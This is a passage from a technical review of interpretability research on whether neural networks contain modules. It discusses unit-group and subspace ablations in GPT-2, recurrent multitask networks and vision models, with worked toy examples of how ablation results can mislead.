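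The researchers extracted ten groups of co-active units from a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news articles by topic, then removed one group at a time. The intact model was 86.1 per cent accurate. Removing any one of six groups lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points, but removing any one of the other four lowered it to between 57.5 and 70.4 per cent. One of these four had only 15 units. The researchers then removed all ten groups together, which made up less than 2 per cent of the units, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing a random 15 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

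| Task for GPT-2 | Intact | Random 15% removed | Ten groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| Sorting news articles | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Judging whether sentences are paraphrases | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |

The random control shows that the damage doesn't depend only on how many units are missing. But the random units came from any layer and could have any level of activity, so the control doesn't show that the grouped units matter because they are active together. Liu and colleagues kept only the units with the strongest signals in each component, so the groups may matter because their units are unusually active. A closer control would use units that are equally active and come from the same layers but don't form a group.

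In the two larger models, the damage was so severe that it is weak evidence about separate jobs. Removing ten groups from Qwen2.5-3B lowered accuracy to zero on five of seven tasks, including some with only two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time. The model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, much as Llama-7B did without its super weight. Liu and colleagues report no random control for these models. To show that two groups do separate jobs, they would need to find one whose removal harms news sorting but not grammar, and another whose removal does the reverse.

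Liu and colleagues also tested whether a subset of units is enough for a task. GPT-2 sorted news with 86.0 per cent accuracy when they kept only 1,281 of the 9,216 units, chosen from 256 components. The task therefore needs only a small part of the units' outputs, but this result doesn't show whether that part divides into modules.

### Modular wiring without separate functions

Clustering by weights assumes that strongly connected units work together. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this in a network whose wiring they could control. It had two groups of 100 recurrent units, and each group received a different handwritten digit. The correct output was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other group only one piece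 of information, whether that digit was odd or even.

Every unit could connect to every other unit in its own group. Between the groups, Béna and Goodman allowed a fraction p of the possible connections, from a single one in each direction to all 10,000. For this design, the modularity score of the wiring is

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

so it is 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear.

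They measured specialisation in three ways. One was to pass each group's output through only five units and train a new readout to name each digit from them. The narrow passage was necessary because a readout from all 100 units could name the digit even if the recurrent weights were random and untrained, so its success would have revealed nothing about what the group had learned to compute. They also searched for the 5 per cent of the network's weights that were best at naming each digit and checked which group contained them. Finally, they tested how similar a group's activity stayed when one digit remained the same and the other changed. They converted each measurement to a score:

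specialisation = (own digit − other digit) / (own digit + other digit)

If the readout from one group gave the group's digit 90 per cent of the time and the other digit 10 per cent of the time, its specialisation would be 0.8.

All three scores rose as the wiring became more modular, but not until it was already highly modular. At a Q of 0.35, where about 18 per cent of the possible connections between the groups remained, the groups showed little or no specialisation. The readout and activity scores began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1 per cent of those connections remained. A group of units can therefore be much more densely connected internally than to other units and still not do a separate job.

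A later version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), adds that specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had few resources. Specialisation also changed during a computation, so a group of units could count as a module for only part of the time.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing the weights into clusters during training lowers accuracy and doesn't give the clusters meaningful roles in the task. The paper proposes making groups of units compete for inputs instead, which led different groups to become active on different classes of input.

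### Recovering a known structure

Modular wiring is more informative when a network has no unnecessary connections. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used tasks with known structure to test whether the connections in such a network reveal a task's parts. In one task, two outputs depend only on inputs x1 and x2, and two others depend only on x3 and x4. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between the two and added up the products. In ordinary networks with two or three hidden layers, inputs were not reliably more strongly connected to the outputs that depend on them than to the other outputs.

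These networks gave every answer correctly, so x1 could not have had much effect on the irrelevant outputs. Its effects along different paths presumably cancelled, and a measure that ignores signs can't detect cancellation. No separation was visible in the connection strengths, but the network may still have kept the two computations apart in some other way.

Patil and colleagues then removed the units with the lowest scores for activation times derivative from each network, retrained it, and repeated this until it could no longer match its original accuracy. They went back one step and removed the smallest weights in the same way. Finally, they grouped the units in each layer by which later units they could still reach, and merged groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections ran between them. Grouping by outgoing connections uses downstream information about where a unit's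 signals can go, but not about how large their effects are.

In one test with a clear correct division, the network had to identify two handwritten digits shown side by side. The method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. It did less well when the network had to compute three logical functions from the two digits. It usually found the three output modules, but it reliably found the two input modules only in deeper networks, and it rarely divided the middle layers correctly.

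Patil and colleagues knew the task's structure, so they could check the modules without ablation. But they found these modules in a pruned network, and an unpruned network trained on the same two digits might mix the computations in ways that pruning removes. Their result therefore doesn't show that clustering would work without pruning.

### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

All these studies group whole units. Research on recurrent networks that learn many tasks shows what this can miss. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained each network on 20 short tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys. In some tasks, the network had to report the direction of a stimulus or the opposite direction, sometimes after a delay. In others, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. They clustered the units by how much their activity varied during each task, which is upstream information. When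 they silenced a cluster, the network got worse at tasks that shared a particular computation but not at the others.

This selective damage is good evidence of modules, because the clustering did not guarantee it. But the clusters appeared in networks with activation functions such as softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive. Networks with tanh units, whose activations can be negative, lacked clear clusters.

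Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied how such networks carry out the tasks by treating the activations of all the units at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and tracing how this point moved. In tasks with a delay, it moved to a ring of points where it could stay, and its position on the ring stored the direction of the stimulus. Several tasks used the same ring. During the delay, the ring lay at right angles to the output weights, so the stored direction did not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring turned so that it did. The direction could be decoded throughout, but its effect on the output changed within a trial.

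Driscoll and colleagues could then explain why lesioning a cluster impaired only some tasks, by identifying which step of the computation failed. In a softplus network, silencing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. The network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but the ring barely turned towards the output when it was time to respond. Silencing another cluster harmed tasks that required a response in the opposite direction, and hardly changed how the network handled the ordinary versions of those tasks.

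The tanh networks shared computations between tasks in much the same way. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that these networks also had clusters, but that the clusters were "not aligned to unit axes", meaning that each cluster corresponded to combinations of units. They suggest that a network keeps computations from interfering by using patterns of activity at right angles to one another. Two patterns are at right angles if the products of their matching entries add up to zero, as for (1, 1) and (1, −1). If activations can't be negative, the sum is zero only if every product is zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. Separate computations therefore tend to end up in separate units in these networks, but not in tanh networks, where activations can be negative.

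Brains may also organise tasks by combinations of cells. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neural activity in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, they report that the same subspaces of activity (sets of weighted combinations of units or cells) represented relevant information in several tasks. Recordings alone can't show whether the monkeys would fail a task without a particular subspace.

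### Two jobs in the same two units

A network with two units shows how two jobs can be separate even though every unit takes part in both. It receives two independent signals, a and b, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Task A is to report a, and task B is to report b:

h1 = (a − b)/2 and h2 = (a + b)/2

yA = h1 + h2 and yB = h2 − h1

The outputs are exactly a and b. If a researcher removes h1, both outputs become (a + b)/2, which is right when the signals are equal and 0 when they differ. If the researcher removes h2 instead, both outputs are right when the signals differ and 0 when they are equal. If an output of 0 is replaced by a random guess, removing either unit lowers accuracy on both tasks to 75 per cent.

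Now plot the two activations as a point on a plane, and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The coordinates on the new axes are

z1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 = a/√2 and z2 = (h2 − h1)/√2 = b/√2

so each new coordinate carries only one signal. To remove z1, the researcher calculates both new coordinates, sets z1 to zero, and converts the result back to h1 and h2.

| Part removed | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
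|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| h1 | 75% | 75% |
| h2 | 75% | 75% |
| z1 | 50% | 100% |
| z2 | 100% | 50% |

Removing each of the two directions in turn produces a double dissociation, but no grouping of these units does. The rotation changes which parts the researcher removes, not the network itself.

### Ablating subspaces

Saha and colleagues used this kind of ablation on recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on 11 tasks based on those of Yang and colleagues. They looked for two subspaces, each with enough information for a linear readout to perform one of two tasks. They tried sets of whole units, then directions at right angles (a rotation), then directions at any angle (a general linear map). At every time step, they set one subspace to zero and let the network carry on. To score the result, they used a double dissociation index:

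index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

An intended loss is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation should harm, and an unintended loss is the drop on the task that it should spare. Negative results count as 0. In the two-unit network above, the index is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the units and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the rotated directions.

In one comparison, the tasks were to report the opposite direction to a stimulus and to report the stronger of two stimuli.

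| Parts removed | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by selectivity for a task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's score of 0.00 means that at least one ablation did at least as much harm to the task it should have spared as to the task it was meant to disrupt. Searching for a better division of the units raised the score only to 0.08.

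The difference between 0.37 and 0.47 is less informative than the difference between 0.00 and 0.37, because Saha and colleagues started the search for a general map from the best rotation and kept whichever version scored highest on an estimate of the index. This gave the general map, which is more flexible, a built-in advantage.

In another experiment, though, only general maps worked. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicated which to report. The index was close to zero for units and for rotations, whatever the size of the subspaces. With a general map and 15 dimensions per subspace, it averaged 0.28 over ten networks. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and accuracy on colour by less than 4 per cent.

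This can happen when the patterns for two signals are not at right angles. Suppose signal a adds to h1 alone, while signal b adds equally to both units:

h1 = a + b and h2 = b

yA = h1 − h2 and yB = h2

A researcher has to remove activity along (1, 0) to remove a without changing yB, and along (1, 1) to remove b without changing yA. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can provide both, but a general linear map can.

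In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion. It accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent, so accuracy hardly depended on the information it carried.

The results for vision and language models are weaker evidence of modules. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for the content and style of images, and for the grammar and meaning of sentences. They tested each subspace by finding an image's or sentence's nearest neighbours within it. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When each subspace had to be a group of whole units, both ratios were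 close to 1.

The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but retrieval uses only activations. The results therefore show that the subspaces carry different information, but not that the model uses them for different jobs. Saha and colleagues suggest testing whether removing the content subspace harms object recognition but not texture judgments.

### Whether the map creates the separation

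A general linear map of 256 units has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, so it might produce a double dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

They first looked at pairs of tasks that share a computation, which should be hard to separate. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. Another pair combined the same comparison with a version in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs was at most 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

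They also tried to produce a separation artificially in the networks that judged motion and colour:

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

The random maps stretched and squeezed the space as much as the trained ones but in random directions, so distortion alone doesn't produce the effect. Training on shuffled answers allowed just as much freedom, but there was no real pattern to find. Shuffling the labels for content and style in Swin-Base likewise reduced retrieval to about chance. The method also failed to separate the full content of a digit image from the digit's identity, which is the correct result because anything that specifies the content also specifies the digit.

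These controls make it unlikely that the map itself created the separation, but they don't show that the network normally uses the subspaces the map found. Intervening on a direction may affect the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion in experiments that replace the activity along a direction with its value from another input, and shows that it can also happen with larger subspaces.

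Zeroing a direction can cause the same problem. Consider a network with one input x and three units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x

y = 2h2 + h3

Unit h1 carries information about x but has no effect on the output. Unit h2 could affect the output but never becomes active. The third unit does all the work. Now suppose a researcher removes the component of the activity along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally:

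| Intervention when x = 1 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined direction set to zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Removing this direction eliminates the output, although setting both units to zero doesn't change it. The removal takes away half of h1's activity and adds the same amount to h2 with the opposite sign. This new activity in h2 cancels the real signal from h3. The researcher might conclude that the network computes y through the combined direction, even though that direction plays no part in the computation.

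Random maps and shuffled answers can't rule out this mistake, because the misleading direction does carry information about x. A map trained on the correct answers can find that direction, while a random map or one trained on shuffled answers probably won't. The mistake is somewhat less likely in Saha and colleagues' work, because they trained their maps to find directions that carry task information, not directions whose removal does the most damage. But a general linear map can read a signal along one direction and remove activity along another, so it can disturb a normally inactive part of the network more easily than a rotation can.

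The three-unit network is also a reason to compare the harm from removing a direction with the harm from removing a larger subspace that contains it. If removing the direction alone does much more harm, that harm may come from activity the ablation has added.
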